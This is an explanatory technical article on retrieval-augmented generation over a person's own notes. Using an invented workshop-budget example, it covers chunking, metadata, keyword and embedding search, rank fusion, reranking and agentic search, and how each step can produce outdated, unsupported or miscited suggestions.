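# Retrieval-augmented generation over a user's own notes: how it produces suggestions, how it fails, and whether it reduces hallucination

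## What it means to ground an assistant in someone's notes

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of texts and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which uses them to write its output. Organisations use RAG to answer questions from manuals, project reports and case records. It can also let an assistant work from one person's notes, mail and documents. Developers call such an assistant "grounded" in the notes, meaning that its output should be based on passages the user could open and read. Whether the output is based on them depends on a series of steps, most of which happen before the model starts writing.

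### What a model knows from training

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, and what it learns about the world along the way is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. These numbers stop changing when training ends. Anthropic's *Models overview*, a page for developers, gives June 2026 as the date when the current Claude models' knowledge ends. Later events are missing from the parameters, and so is any text that was not in the training data. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, lists both a client's files and yesterday's news as things a model cannot answer questions about.

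The trouble is that the model often answers anyway. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation is statistical. Spelling follows patterns, so a model that has processed enough text makes few spelling mistakes. Birthdays follow none, and knowing a million of them is no help with the next. For facts of this kind they derive a lower bound: after the first stage of training, a model should hallucinate on at least the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays occur once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. (The facts that turn up once serve as an estimate of how many never turned up at all.)

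A fact in a private note never appears in the training data. Later training could in principle teach the model to answer "I don't know" when asked about such a fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage that answer because they award points only for correct ones. A model that developers tune to do well on such tests learns to guess. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that do not exist, describes it as well established that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in the training data. It finds that models treat nonexistent concepts much like rare ones. A model probably treats the name of someone's private project much like a name that the testers made up.

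### An invented example

A hypothetical user has 3,000 notes totaling 1.5 million tokens. A token is the unit of text a model processes, and it can be as short as a character or as long as a word. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb that one token is about three quarters of an English word, so the collection holds roughly 1.1 million words, or about 375 per note. A program has split the notes into 6,000 pieces of about 250 tokens each.

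Ana has asked the user about the budget for a workshop, and the user is writing back. A note from March gives the budget as 4,000 euros, and one from June gives it as 6,500. The June figure is current, but neither note refers to the other. A model working from its parameters alone could produce 6,500 only by luck.

There are two ways to supply the missing fact without searching. One is to train the model further on the notes, which developers call fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues point out that this requires access to the model's parameters, which many providers do not give, and that it degrades what the model could already do. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, which found that a model may learn new facts more slowly than facts that fit what it already knows, and may then hallucinate more about the old ones. A simpler objection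 is that notes change. The budget changed between March and June, and each such change would require more training. Even then, the model could not show the user where its figure came from.

The other way is to paste all the notes into the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. This is reasonable for a small collection, but these notes have 1.5 million tokens and the current Claude models accept only 1 million. It is also expensive. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 4 dollars per million input tokens, so a full prompt costs 4 dollars for every suggestion, while ten pieces of 250 tokens each cost one cent in total. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, which can narrow the gap, but it remains large for an assistant that might make dozens of suggestions a day.

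### From note to suggestion

Searching avoids both problems. The form of RAG common today, described in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026), carries over to personal notes with little change.

The program extracts the text from each note in advance and splits it into chunks, each of which it will later retrieve whole or not at all. An embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that lie close together. A database stores the embeddings as a personal index, which in this case has 6,000 entries.

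The remaining steps run while the user is writing to Ana. The program forms a query, perhaps from Ana's question or the half-written reply, and the same embedding model converts it into numbers. The program retrieves the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the query, perhaps the top ten, and combines them with Ana's message, the draft and some instructions in a prompt. This prompt is the context, and apart from its parameters, it is all the model has for this suggestion. The model generates a sentence such as "The workshop budget is 6,500 euros", and the program shows it or holds it back.

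Weber notes that the language model plays no part in retrieval in this arrangement. If the March chunk ranks third and the June chunk eleventh, the model writes its sentence from a context that gives the budget as 4,000 euros and contains no sign of another figure.

Newer systems often let the model do the searching. Tang and colleagues distinguish pipelines from agents by who decides the control flow. The designer of a pipeline fixes the order of the steps beforehand, including any loops, while the model in an agent chooses as it runs whether to retrieve, what to retrieve and how often. An agent that found the March note could search again for a later figure, but it could also stop there, so letting the model decide doesn't guarantee a better decision.

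### Where the method came from

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced the name and aimed to fix some shortcomings of models that store all their knowledge in their parameters. Such models are hard to update, give little insight into where an answer came from, and may hallucinate. The paper combined the model's parameters, called parametric memory, with a non-parametric memory, an index of Wikipedia split into 21 million chunks of 100 words. Replacing the index updated the system's knowledge without retraining the model. This is most of the appeal for personal notes, because the assistant can use the June note once it is in the index.

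Their system handled the passages more explicitly than most present ones. For a question x, an answer y and a retrieved passage z, one of its two versions computed

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

with the sum running over the best-matching passages. The first factor measures how well a passage matches the question, and the second how likely the answer is given that passage. Suppose that only the March and June notes come back, that the retriever gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and that the model simply copies the figure from whichever note it has. Then 4,000 euros gets a probability of 0.6 and wins. Neither factor contains the date of a note or any measure of whether its content is still true. In the form that Weber describes, all the chunks go into one prompt and the model weighs them against each other internally, so the formula is gone. A date can now influence the result, provided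 that it is in the prompt and the model takes account of it.

Lewis and colleagues also found that their model sometimes answered correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, it did so in 11.8% of such cases. This is useful for questions that Wikipedia can answer, because the model's parameters hold much of Wikipedia. But a model that fills a gap in the notes this way is guessing, because its parameters hold nothing about Ana's workshop.

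The idea of searching a person's own files while they write is much older. *Remembrance Agent* (Rhodes and Starner, 1996) describes a program of that name built at the MIT Media Lab. It ran inside Emacs, a text editor that people also used for mail and web access, and followed what the user typed and read. A retrieval system called SMART indexed the user's mail, notes and other documents every night, and ranked them during use by the words they shared with the current text. The best matches appeared at the bottom of the screen, one per line, normally three or four and never more than nine. A line for an old mail gave the sender, date, subject and a relevance score. Users could set the top line to draw on the last 500 words, the middle lines on the last 50 and the bottom line on the last 10, so that the display followed both the general subject and any digression. A key combination opened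 the full document.

Several of their observations still apply. Documents with a single "nugget" of information made the best suggestions, and they planned to break longer ones into pieces for indexing, which is now called chunking. They also distinguished relevant suggestions from useful ones. The announcement of a dance event is highly relevant to a user who receives mail about ballroom dancing, but it may be of no use if the event took place six months ago. They considered the date field especially important for that reason. The March budget note may likewise be relevant but too old to be useful.

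The Remembrance Agent pointed to a document, and the user read the original. It could suggest an unhelpful document, or bring up the March note, but it could not misstate a figure because it wrote no text of its own. An assistant that drafts the sentence for Ana saves the user from reading the original, but it also removes the check that reading provided.

### Answers on request and suggestions nobody asked for

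Rhodes and Starner distinguished programs that act on request, those that wait for a trigger such as an approaching meeting, and those that run continuously. They wanted the third kind because a search on request only helps people who know there is something to look for. They also expected many of the suggestions to be useless, since no program could reliably tell when a document would help. So their program, the Remembrance Agent, always displayed something, in plain text without colour, and changed it only every ten seconds or so. If lines had appeared only when the relevance score crossed a threshold, each new one would have distracted the user.

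Gemini Notebook, called NotebookLM until July 2026 (Woodward, *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*, 2026), answers questions about sources that the user uploads. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini Notebook*, when a notebook has many sources, the program first retrieves the information most relevant to the question and then builds a response from it, with citations in the text. The page advises users who get no answer to rephrase the question more specifically. Google's *Use chat in Gemini Notebook* states that chat responses draw only on the user's sources, but it also describes newer, experimental functions that can search the web, so the product as a whole is no longer limited to those sources.

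When a mail arrives, Gmail's Suggested Replies may offer a complete response at the bottom of it, without the user asking a question. According to Google's help page, the personalised version takes details from the user's other mail, such as flight times or hotel booking codes. A "Sources" link above the suggestion leads to the mails behind it. The reply to Ana is very similar, but uses a budget instead of a booking code.

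A user who types a question tells the program what information is missing and expects a reply, even if the reply is that the notes contain nothing. To make an unasked suggestion, the program has to infer the question from a message or a draft, and it may infer the wrong one. However, abstention (showing nothing when the evidence is lacking) is a much easier choice here than in a chat, because a user who never asked will seldom notice that a suggestion is missing.

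### Three faults that share a name

People tend to call any wrong output from such a system a hallucination, and the research literature doesn't use the word consistently either. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods, but mention a common alternative that covers any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. They also report a distinction between hallucinations that contradict the prompt and those that contradict the training data or the outside world. These definitions can classify the same output differently when an assistant works from notes, because it may repeat a false note or add a true statement that the notes don't support. It is clearer to call an output faithful when the retrieved passages support every claim in it, whether or not the passages are true, and to reserve "hallucination" for a claim stated as fact that neither the sources nor outside facts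 support.

Suppose the assistant suggests "The budget is 6,500 euros, including catering", and no note mentions catering. The addition is an unsupported claim, and if the budget does not include catering, it is also a hallucination. The model may have added it because budgets in its training data often include catering. Such errors can occur even when the right passage is in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", a question that contains everything needed to answer it, and in ten trials the model returned 2 or 3. Some unsupported claims are harmless, such as a correct remark that 15 August is a public holiday in Italy. Comparing the suggestion with the retrieved passages exposes unsupported claims but does not show which ones are harmless.

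"The budget is 4,000 euros" is wrong in a different way, because it is out of date. The March note supports it word for word, so the output is faithful and will pass a check against that note. A note that was wrong when the user wrote it has the same effect. Making the model more faithful to its context won't prevent these errors, and may make them more consistent. To catch the outdated budget, the program has to find the June note as well, or the user has to remember it.

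The assistant can also write "The budget is 6,500 euros" and cite the March note. The claim is true and the notes support it, but the citation points to the wrong note. This can lead to a wrong reply, even though it looks like the mildest of the three faults. A careful user who opens the March note will find 4,000 euros there, and may well change the reply to Ana to that wrong figure before sending it. A test that checks only the figure in the suggestion would count it as correct.

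## Preparing notes for search

A program builds the personal index before anyone has asked a question, so, as Tang and colleagues point out, it gets no feedback during indexing on whether its choices were right. If it separates a sentence from its heading or misreads a digit, the error goes unnoticed until weeks later, when the search misses the note or the model copies the wrong digit into a reply.

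### Extracting the text

Notes in plain text or Markdown, a format that marks headings and lists with simple symbols, need almost no extraction. Email needs more care, because a reply often quotes the messages before it. If a June email quotes a March email that gives the old budget of 4,000 euros, a program that treats the two as one text will index that budget with a June date.

PDFs and scans cause the most trouble. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a test of programs that extract text from documents, lists changed digits, misspelled names and a dropped "not" among the critical errors. Some errors are hard to see. When the identifier CA3310021 becomes CA331OO21, with the letter O in place of each zero, a search for the exact identifier fails. A changed digit is worse, because the search can still succeed. If the program reads 6,500 as 6,800 in a scanned agreement, the assistant may find the right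 chunk, copy it correctly, cite it and still give Ana the wrong budget.

Text extraction can scramble a table even when it reads every character correctly. Suppose an attachment lists several events in rows, with their March and June budgets in columns. A program that reads down the columns produces a list of events followed by a list of figures, so nothing connects the workshop to its budget of 6,500. The chunk's embedding still resembles that of a budget, so the search may well return it, but the language model has no reliable way to match the figures to the events. Some splitters, such as one described in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), keep table rows and lists together in one chunk, but this helps only if the extraction recognised the table. If the program extracts no text from a scan, the scan is missing from the index, and the user gets no warning unless the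 program reports empty notes.

### Where to cut

The 3,000 notes average 500 tokens, so many can stay whole, but cutting the longer ones can cause problems. Suppose the June note contains meeting minutes, with a heading that names the workshop, a page of discussion, and the sentence "We agreed on 6,500" near the end. If the note is cut in the middle of the discussion, the chunk with that sentence may mention neither the workshop nor a budget. Its embedding will probably be far from the embedding of Ana's question, so the search may return only the March note. Even if the search returns the chunk, the model may attach the figure to another event.

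The simplest method cuts the text into fixed windows, for example every 250 tokens, even if the cut falls mid-sentence. Śmigielski, Rajkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that this took less than a second on each of their datasets. Developers often let neighbouring windows overlap, so that a sentence at a boundary is complete in at least one of them. The evidence that this helps is weak. Bennani and Moslonka (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, found no measurable benefit from overlaps of 10 to 20%. Their retriever matched weighted words, but *Chunk Twice, Embed Once* (2025) tested embedding models on chemistry texts and reports that average scores mostly fell as overlap grew. An overlap of 20% multiplies the number of chunks by 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25, which turns 6,000 into 7,500. It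 would still not put the June note's heading and figure in the same chunk, because they are a page apart.

Splitting at headings or paragraph breaks takes about as little computation as splitting into fixed-size windows. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared paragraphs with 256-token windows on six collections, using nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards relevant results near the top. Paragraphs did better on average with three of four embedding models, but never by more than 0.02. *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) reports a much larger gap, 0.459 for groups of paragraphs against 0.244 for fixed windows, but those windows were a very weak baseline because they held only 100 characters, roughly one sentence.

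Mangla (2026), in *Upgrade the Retriever First*, used more realistic windows and got mixed results. In scientific papers, chunks that began at headings captured 42.5% of the needed evidence within a 512-token limit, compared with 35.0% for overlapping 256-token windows. In software documentation, the windows scored 2.9 points higher on a related measure. Mangla notes that the evidence there consisted of long sections, which suit windows. A single agreed figure in a set of minutes looks more like the evidence in the scientific papers.

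Many personal notes have no headings. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026) removed the headings from Wikipedia articles and scientific papers and had a language model divide the texts into titled sections. Retrieval worked as well with these sections as with the original ones on the papers, but the original sections scored 0.013 higher on Wikipedia, measured by a variant of nDCG.

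A language model can also choose the boundaries. LumberChunker, for example, gives the model successive paragraphs and asks where the topic changes. Zhou and colleagues found that it processed 1.11 documents per second, compared with 1,854 for splitting at paragraphs. At these rates the 3,000 notes would take 45 minutes instead of two seconds, which is tolerable for a job that runs once. LumberChunker did no better than paragraph splitting at finding the right document in a collection, but it was 18 to 23% better at finding a passage within a single book, where the topic shifts are probably easier to recognise. In tests by Śmigielski and colleagues, it finished within 48 hours on only four of eleven datasets, and those four took 8.4 hours on average.

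*Document Retrieval-Aware Chunking (D-RAC)* (2026) describes a safer way to do this kind of splitting. The program numbers every block of text. The model receives short previews of the blocks and returns only lists of numbers, so it can't reword anything. The program then checks that every block is in a chunk, but it can't detect text lost during extraction because the check starts from the extracted version.

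In late chunking, the embedding model processes the whole note before it is cut into chunks, rather than processing each chunk alone. The model produces a list of numbers for every token, so the numbers for "We agreed on 6,500" reflect the heading. The program then averages these lists within each chunk. This takes one long pass per note and no call to a language model, but as *Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* (2025) points out, it requires an embedding model that accepts long texts and exposes its numbers for individual tokens.

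Results for late chunking vary a lot. With fixed windows, Zhou and colleagues measured average changes between −0.6% and +7.2% across collections, depending on the embedding model. Within single books, they found that results fell for all four models, by 4 to 53% on average, and they suspect that the chunks of a document become too similar to tell apart. Within single papers, Mangla measured an 11.4-point drop in recall, the share of needed passages that the search finds. Late chunking would probably also worsen search within a long diary or a running log of meetings. Even when it improves the search, it leaves the text of the chunk unchanged, so the model that writes to Ana still receives a bare "We agreed on 6,500".

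A sensible default is to keep short notes whole and split longer ones at headings or paragraph breaks. The evidence above does not strongly support a more elaborate method, especially for a collection of only a few thousand notes. *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) tested eight methods on collections of 10,000 or more documents and found that significant differences between them generally became more common as the collections grew.

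### Adding the words a chunk lacks

A program can repair most bad cuts without calling a model, by copying a note's title and headings to the start of each chunk. The June chunk then begins "Minutes, June > Workshop with Ana", which provides the context needed for both the search and the language model. *Structure-Aware Semantic Chunking with Title-Chain Prefixes* (2026) reports that removing such prefixes changed the top result for 86.9% of queries, but a changed ranking is not necessarily a better one. Kuehlkamp and colleagues compared real headings with a placebo, headings taken from other documents in the same format. The real headings scored higher by 0.010 on Wikipedia and 0.016 on the papers, so their content helps slightly. Mangla found no detectable effect within single papers and suggests that headings mainly help to separate documents, which a search through 3,000 notes has to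 do.

In contextual retrieval, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, a language model reads the whole document and adds a line or two of context to each chunk, such as "From the June minutes; gives the budget for Ana's workshop". *CRAwLeR* (2026), a paper on legal search, cites Anthropic's own evaluations, in which the added context reduced failures to find relevant chunks in the top 20 results by 35%. The reduction was 49% when keyword retrieval (BM25), which matches words, was added, and 67% when a reranker, a slower model that reorders the first results, was added as well.

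Other researchers have found much smaller gains from adding context. On one collection of 10,000 documents, Caspari and colleagues measured changes in recall among the top 100 results of between −0.6 and +1.3 points compared with plain windows. Kuehlkamp and colleagues got better results by splitting at section boundaries without adding context than by adding context to fixed windows. One person could at least afford to add context. If every note had the average length of 500 tokens, 6,000 calls, each with a note and a 250-token chunk, would use 4.5 million input tokens. That would cost 18 dollars at the price of Claude Opus 5.5, plus the output. Long notes cost disproportionately more because the model reads the whole note again for every chunk.

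Search can miss a complete chunk when the query is worded differently. Ana might ask "How much can we spend on the venue and food?", while the note uses the word "budget". One remedy, from a method called Doc2query, is to have a model write questions that a chunk would answer and index them with its text. Mangla tested a version that uses one model call per chunk to write two or three questions, a title, a summary and some keywords. With keyword retrieval, this raised recall on the scientific papers by 8.7 points over the heading prefix. The gain was 1.5 points with the strongest embedding model and 0.4 with a reranker, both small enough to be due to chance.

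Much of the gain came from questions that used a word missing from the chunk but present in the generated text. Such mismatches were likely because the people who wrote the questions had seen only each paper's title and abstract. Users searching their own notes tend to use the same words they used when writing them, which Rhodes and Starner considered an advantage of personal files. But when a suggestion starts from an email Ana wrote, the search uses her words, so the indexed questions may help more.

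Generated text should help the system find notes without serving as evidence for its answers. In Mangla's tests, the answering model received only the original passages. Some systems instead index a machine-written summary in place of the document. On the same collection of 10,000 documents, Caspari and colleagues found that this lowered recall by 3 to 5 points compared with plain windows. A summary can also omit the answer. For example, "The group discussed costs and agreed on a higher budget" is a fair summary of the June note, but it leaves out the figure. A wrong figure in the summary is worse, because checking the answer against the index will not catch it.

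### Fields to keep with each chunk

A chunk also needs some data that its text may not contain. Each field prevents a particular kind of error later on.

| Field | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Date written and date last changed | The March budget looks as current as the June one |
| Title and headings | The model attaches 6,500 to another event |
| Author | Ana's request for a larger budget appears as a decision by the user |
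| Whether the user wrote it | A pasted article, or an earlier draft by the assistant, passes for the user's own view |
| Link to the original | The user cannot check the figure, and the program cannot tell which chunks to remove after a deletion |

Both dates are necessary because either one can mislead. If the user fixes a typo in the March note in July, its last-changed date makes it look newer than the June note. An assistant still needs a way to choose between conflicting dates, but without them it has no basis for choosing.

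Authorship matters because users know the background to their own notes. Rhodes and Starner observed that someone reading another person's files might not realise that a set of instructions was a joke, or that a later message had corrected it. Text written by the assistant needs its own label. Suppose the assistant drafts "The budget is 4,000 euros" and the user sends the mail without noticing the mistake. The program then indexes the sent mail, so the next search finds two texts that give the budget as 4,000 euros, and the newer one appears to be by the user.

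### Embedding and storage

The embedding model now processes each chunk together with any added headings or questions. The four models that Merola and Singh (2025), in *Reconstructing Context*, compared all produce 1,024 numbers per text. At four bytes per number, the index needs

6,000 × 1,024 × 4 bytes = 24,576,000 bytes,

or about 25 MB, plus the text and the fields. This fits easily in the memory of a phone. Comparing a query with every chunk takes about 6 million multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do in milliseconds.

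Large collections often use approximate search, which examines only a promising part of the index and sometimes misses the closest chunk. Vectors of this size for the 21 million Wikipedia chunks that Lewis and colleagues used would take up 86 GB, so the reduced computation can justify an occasional miss. A collection of 6,000 chunks is small enough for the program to compare the query with every chunk, so if the June chunk doesn't appear, the user can rule out approximate search as the cause.

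### Edits and deletions

The Remembrance Agent indexed notes nightly, so a note changed in the morning stayed out of date in the index until that night. A current program can store a fingerprint of each note, a short code computed from its text, and process only the notes whose fingerprint has changed.

When a note changes, the program should remove all of the note's old chunks before adding new ones. Replacing only the edited chunk is risky because an added line shifts every later window, and a new heading changes the prefix of every chunk below it. If the user corrects the March note to 6,500 but old chunks remain, the index contains both figures, and the assistant has to resolve a contradiction that no longer exists in the notes.

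Deletions are easier to miss than edits because they leave no changed text to process. The program has to compare the index with the current list of notes and remove entries for deleted notes, including any summaries and questions that a model generated from them. Otherwise the assistant may quote a note that the user deleted because it was wrong or private, and the link under the suggestion won't work.

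Switching to a new embedding model requires re-embedding every note, because embeddings from two models are not comparable even if both have 1,024 numbers. If the program uses the new model only for new notes, it will rank the older notes more or less at random, and the user will see no error message.

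## Finding the right notes

Indexing the June note doesn't help Ana unless the search returns it. Researchers measure how well a search finds the needed passages with recall at k, the fraction of those passages that appear in the first k results. If G is the set of needed passages and S is the set of the first k results, recall at k is |S ∩ G| / |G|. An assistant needs both budget notes to notice that they disagree, so if the top ten results contain only the March note, recall at 10 is 0.5.

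### Building a query that nobody typed

When the user hasn't asked for a suggestion, the program has to decide how much of the text near the cursor to use as its query. The Remembrance Agent searched with the last 10, 50 and 500 words side by side. If the user has written "Hi Ana, thanks! The budget for the workshop is", those nine words make a good query. But if the draft reads "As for your other question, I think it is", the last few words don't identify the subject, and the program needs Ana's message to determine what "it" refers to.

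A window of 500 words would include Ana's message, but she may also have asked about train times and a colleague's birthday. In *Just-in-Time Information Retrieval Agents* (2000), which describes a later version of the Remembrance Agent, Rhodes and Maes warn that a query on several subjects can favour documents slightly relevant to all of them over one that is very relevant to a single subject. Their program for annotating web pages therefore ran a separate search for each section of a page, plus one for the whole page. A mail assistant could likewise run a separate search for each question in Ana's message.

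Queries taken from email also contain signatures and headers, which their software removed before searching. A street address in Ana's signature, for example, would badly skew a keyword search, because rare words count for more. Her name is worth keeping, preferably as a separate field. Their software compared people, subjects and body text separately, then added the similarities using adjustable weights, so a message from Ana could score well even if its text never mentioned her.

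A language model can also write the query. It could turn the whole exchange into "current budget for the workshop with Ana", which leaves out the trains and the birthday. In a related method, HyDE, the model writes a hypothetical answer and the system searches with that, because a note looks more like an answer than like a question. Tang and colleagues point out that the search will match the generated words whether or not the collection supports them, and that the only sign of a bad rewrite is a weaker answer. If the model makes up "The workshop budget is 5,000 euros", a keyword search may give "5,000" extra weight because it is rare, and return an unrelated invoice. It is safer to search with the original words as well, and to remove any figure the model invented.

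General rewriting can't supply a user's private vocabulary. If the notes call the workshop "the Lisbon thing", a model that hasn't seen them can't guess the phrase. *Personalize Before Retrieve* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that first retrieves the user's five past messages most similar to the query. A language model uses these messages to write five versions of the query in the user's style and some reasoning about what the user means. The program then adds the embeddings of these new texts to the query's embedding, along with a weighted average of the user's whole collection.

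The test of the personalised version used six synthetic users with about 50 questions each, such as "What is my favorite color?" Averaged over three small embedding models, recall at 5 was 0.400 with the plain question, 0.344 with HyDE and 0.453 with the personalised version. When the generated texts were removed and only the average of the collection was left, recall fell to 0.301, so the average lowers recall on its own. On questions about longer chat histories, the gain was often small, for example from 0.893 to 0.905 with one model.

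Six invented people provide little evidence, and the questions were very short. Rhodes and Maes considered expansion less important for automatic queries because the surrounding text already supplies plenty of words. A personal index also removes some ambiguity. In Rhodes and Starner's example, the word "agents" brings up autonomous software in an AI researcher's files and solvents in a chemist's. Personal expansion seems most worthwhile when Ana's words differ from the user's, and a short list of the user's names for people and projects may provide much of the same benefit.

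### Comparing meanings

Dense retrieval is the name for ranking chunks by their embeddings. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| |c|)

The dot product q · c multiplies the two lists of numbers position by position and adds up the results. Dividing by the lengths |q| and |c| makes the score depend only on direction, so it runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Many models produce embeddings of length 1, so for them the dot product alone gives the same score.

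A chunk that covers several subjects usually scores lower. If embeddings had only two numbers, the first for workshops and the second for household errands, a query about the workshop would be (1, 0) and a chunk half about each subject would be (0.71, 0.71). Their cosine would be 0.71, compared with 1 for a chunk purely about the workshop. The numbers in real embeddings don't correspond so neatly to subjects, but the effect is similar. If the March budget is one line in a list of errands, dense retrieval may rank that chunk eighth.

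Embedding search can match "How much can we spend?" to a note about a budget even if they share no words. It is less reliable with details. Two sentences that differ only in whether the budget is 4,000 or 6,500 euros probably have very similar embeddings, and an unfamiliar project name may have little effect on the result.

### Counting shared words

The keyword method BM25 belongs to the same family of formulas as the one in the later Remembrance Agent. A common version is

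score(q, c) = Σ idf(t) · f(t, c) · (k₁ + 1) / (f(t, c) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |c| / L))

with the sum running over the words t in the query. Here f(t, c) is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, |c| is the length of the chunk in words, and L is the average length of all chunks. The constants k₁ and b are settings, often 1.2 and 0.75.

The factor idf(t) gives rare words more weight:

idf(t) = ln(1 + (N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5))

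N is the number of chunks, 6,000 in the example, and n(t) is the number that contain the word. If "workshop" occurs in 60 chunks, its weight is 4.60. "Budget", in 120 chunks, gets 3.91, and "Ana", in 300, gets 2.99. A word like "the" that occurs in 5,900 chunks gets 0.02 and hardly affects the result.

The rest of the formula adjusts for repetition and length. In a chunk of average length, a word that occurs once counts once, and a word that occurs twice counts 1.375 times. However often a word is repeated, it never counts more than k₁ + 1 = 2.2 times, which stops a chunk from ranking first just by repeating "budget" in every line. A single occurrence in a chunk of twice the average length counts only 0.71 times, because a longer text is more likely to contain any given word by chance. The setting b controls the strength of this length correction, and b = 0 switches it off.

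Suppose the program drops greetings and common words from the draft and searches for "Ana", "budget" and "workshop". The March chunk has average length and contains "budget" and "workshop" once each, so it scores 3.91 + 4.60 = 8.51. The June chunk contains "We agreed on 6,500" and begins with the copied heading "Minutes, June > Workshop with Ana". Its only matches, "Ana" and "workshop", are in that heading, so it scores 7.59 instead of zero. A slightly longer chunk about the budget of last year's workshop scores 7.86, so the March note ranks first and the June note third.

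Tang and colleagues consider keyword retrieval the safer choice for names, identifiers and other rare terms, but it can't match a paraphrase. For a query like "How much can we spend?", both budget notes might have scored close to zero.

### Combining the rankings

Hybrid retrieval runs both methods, because they tend to fail on different queries. Their scores are on different scales, so a keyword score of 8.51 can't simply be added to a cosine of 0.71. Reciprocal rank fusion ignores the scores and uses only the positions:

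RRF(c) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank(c))

The sum has one term for each ranking, and a chunk missing from a ranking gets zero for that term. Suppose dense retrieval puts last year's budget first, the June chunk third and the March chunk eighth.

| Chunk | Keyword rank | Dense rank | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of last year's workshop | 2 | 1 | 1/62 + 1/61 = 0.0325 |
| June minutes | 3 | 3 | 1/63 + 1/63 = 0.0317 |
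| March note | 1 | 8 | 1/61 + 1/68 = 0.0311 |

The June chunk overtakes the March chunk although neither method ranked it first. The constant 60 causes this by making the top positions nearly equal in value, so moderate agreement between the methods counts for more than a single first place. With a constant of 0, the March chunk would score 1/1 + 1/8 = 1.125 and the June chunk only 0.667.

Fusion favoured the current figure by luck. The formula contains no dates, so it would have favoured the old budget if the two notes had swapped ranks. It also ranked last year's workshop first. All three chunks would still be in a top ten, so the model that writes the sentence would receive the right figure along with two wrong ones.

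Some systems add up weighted scores instead. Tang and colleagues note that developers usually tune the weights on a set of test queries. Few users have such a set for their own notes, so rank fusion is more convenient.

### Rereading the best results

An embedding model processes the query and the chunk separately, so it has to summarise the chunk before there is a query. A reranker processes the two together and can relate "current budget" to particular words in the chunk. It can also identify a chunk as being about last year's workshop if the text or an added field gives the year.

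Reranking takes one run of the model for each pair, or a long prompt containing many chunks. Reranking all 6,000 chunks would require processing 1.5 million tokens for every suggestion, so a program reranks perhaps the top 50, which contain about 12,500 tokens. This would cost 5 cents at the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and smaller rerankers are much cheaper. Language models can rerank chunks by ordering a list or by comparing them two at a time. Some rerankers also set the number of chunks to keep, which is useful when only one of the 50 is relevant. But no reranker can recover a note that was missing from the first results, so the June chunk would be left out if it ranked 51st.

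Late interaction is a compromise. The model stores an embedding for every token, and the score of a chunk is

Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · cⱼ)

For each query token, the program finds the most similar token in the chunk, then adds up the similarity scores. "Budget" can then match one line in a list of errands without the other lines lowering the score. The index for the example would hold 1.5 million embeddings instead of 6,000, although each can have fewer dimensions.

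### Letting the model search

In agentic search, the language model runs the searches, and some agents work directly on a folder of files. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave theirs three tools: one listed up to 200 names in a folder, one returned up to 30 files containing an exact string, and one opened the first 8,000 characters of a file.

Such an agent might search for "workshop budget" and find nothing, because the March note has "budget for the workshop". It could then search for "workshop" and get 30 files that aren't sorted by relevance. Results depend heavily on the software that runs the agent. With the same model and the same 150 questions, Wang and colleagues' own software scored 86.3, while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored 43.9.

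### How the methods compare as a collection grows

In their comparison, published in July 2026, Wang and colleagues asked 500 questions about a test collection that imitates a fictional company's records, with mail, chats, meeting transcripts and wiki pages. The smallest of 28 versions of the collection had 1,144 documents, including all those needed for the answers, 326 traps that gave a wrong version, date or decision on the same subject, and 99 documents that resembled unanswerable questions. They then added other documents in steps of about 25%, up to a total of 511,959, while keeping the questions and traps the same. One model wrote all the answers, and completeness counted toward the score only if the answer was also correct.

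| Documents | Tokens | File-browsing agent | BM25 | Dense retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 1.7 million | 77.4 | 74.7 | 58.1 |
| 6,980 | 8.5 million | 69.9 | 70.1 | 51.0 |
| 42,587 | 50.2 million | 58.9 | 61.2 | 40.7 |
| 511,959 | 601 million | 30.7 | 50.5 | 29.9 |

In the smallest collection, the agent scored higher than BM25, but their 95% intervals overlap (73.9 to 80.8 for the agent, 71.4 to 77.9 for BM25), so the difference may be due to chance. The agent used 226,000 tokens per question, 39 times as many as BM25. At 4 dollars per million tokens, one suggestion would cost about 90 cents with the agent and 2 cents with BM25. BM25 led in every collection larger than about 10 million tokens. As the collection grew, the agent more often found none of the needed documents, though it still answered well when it found one.

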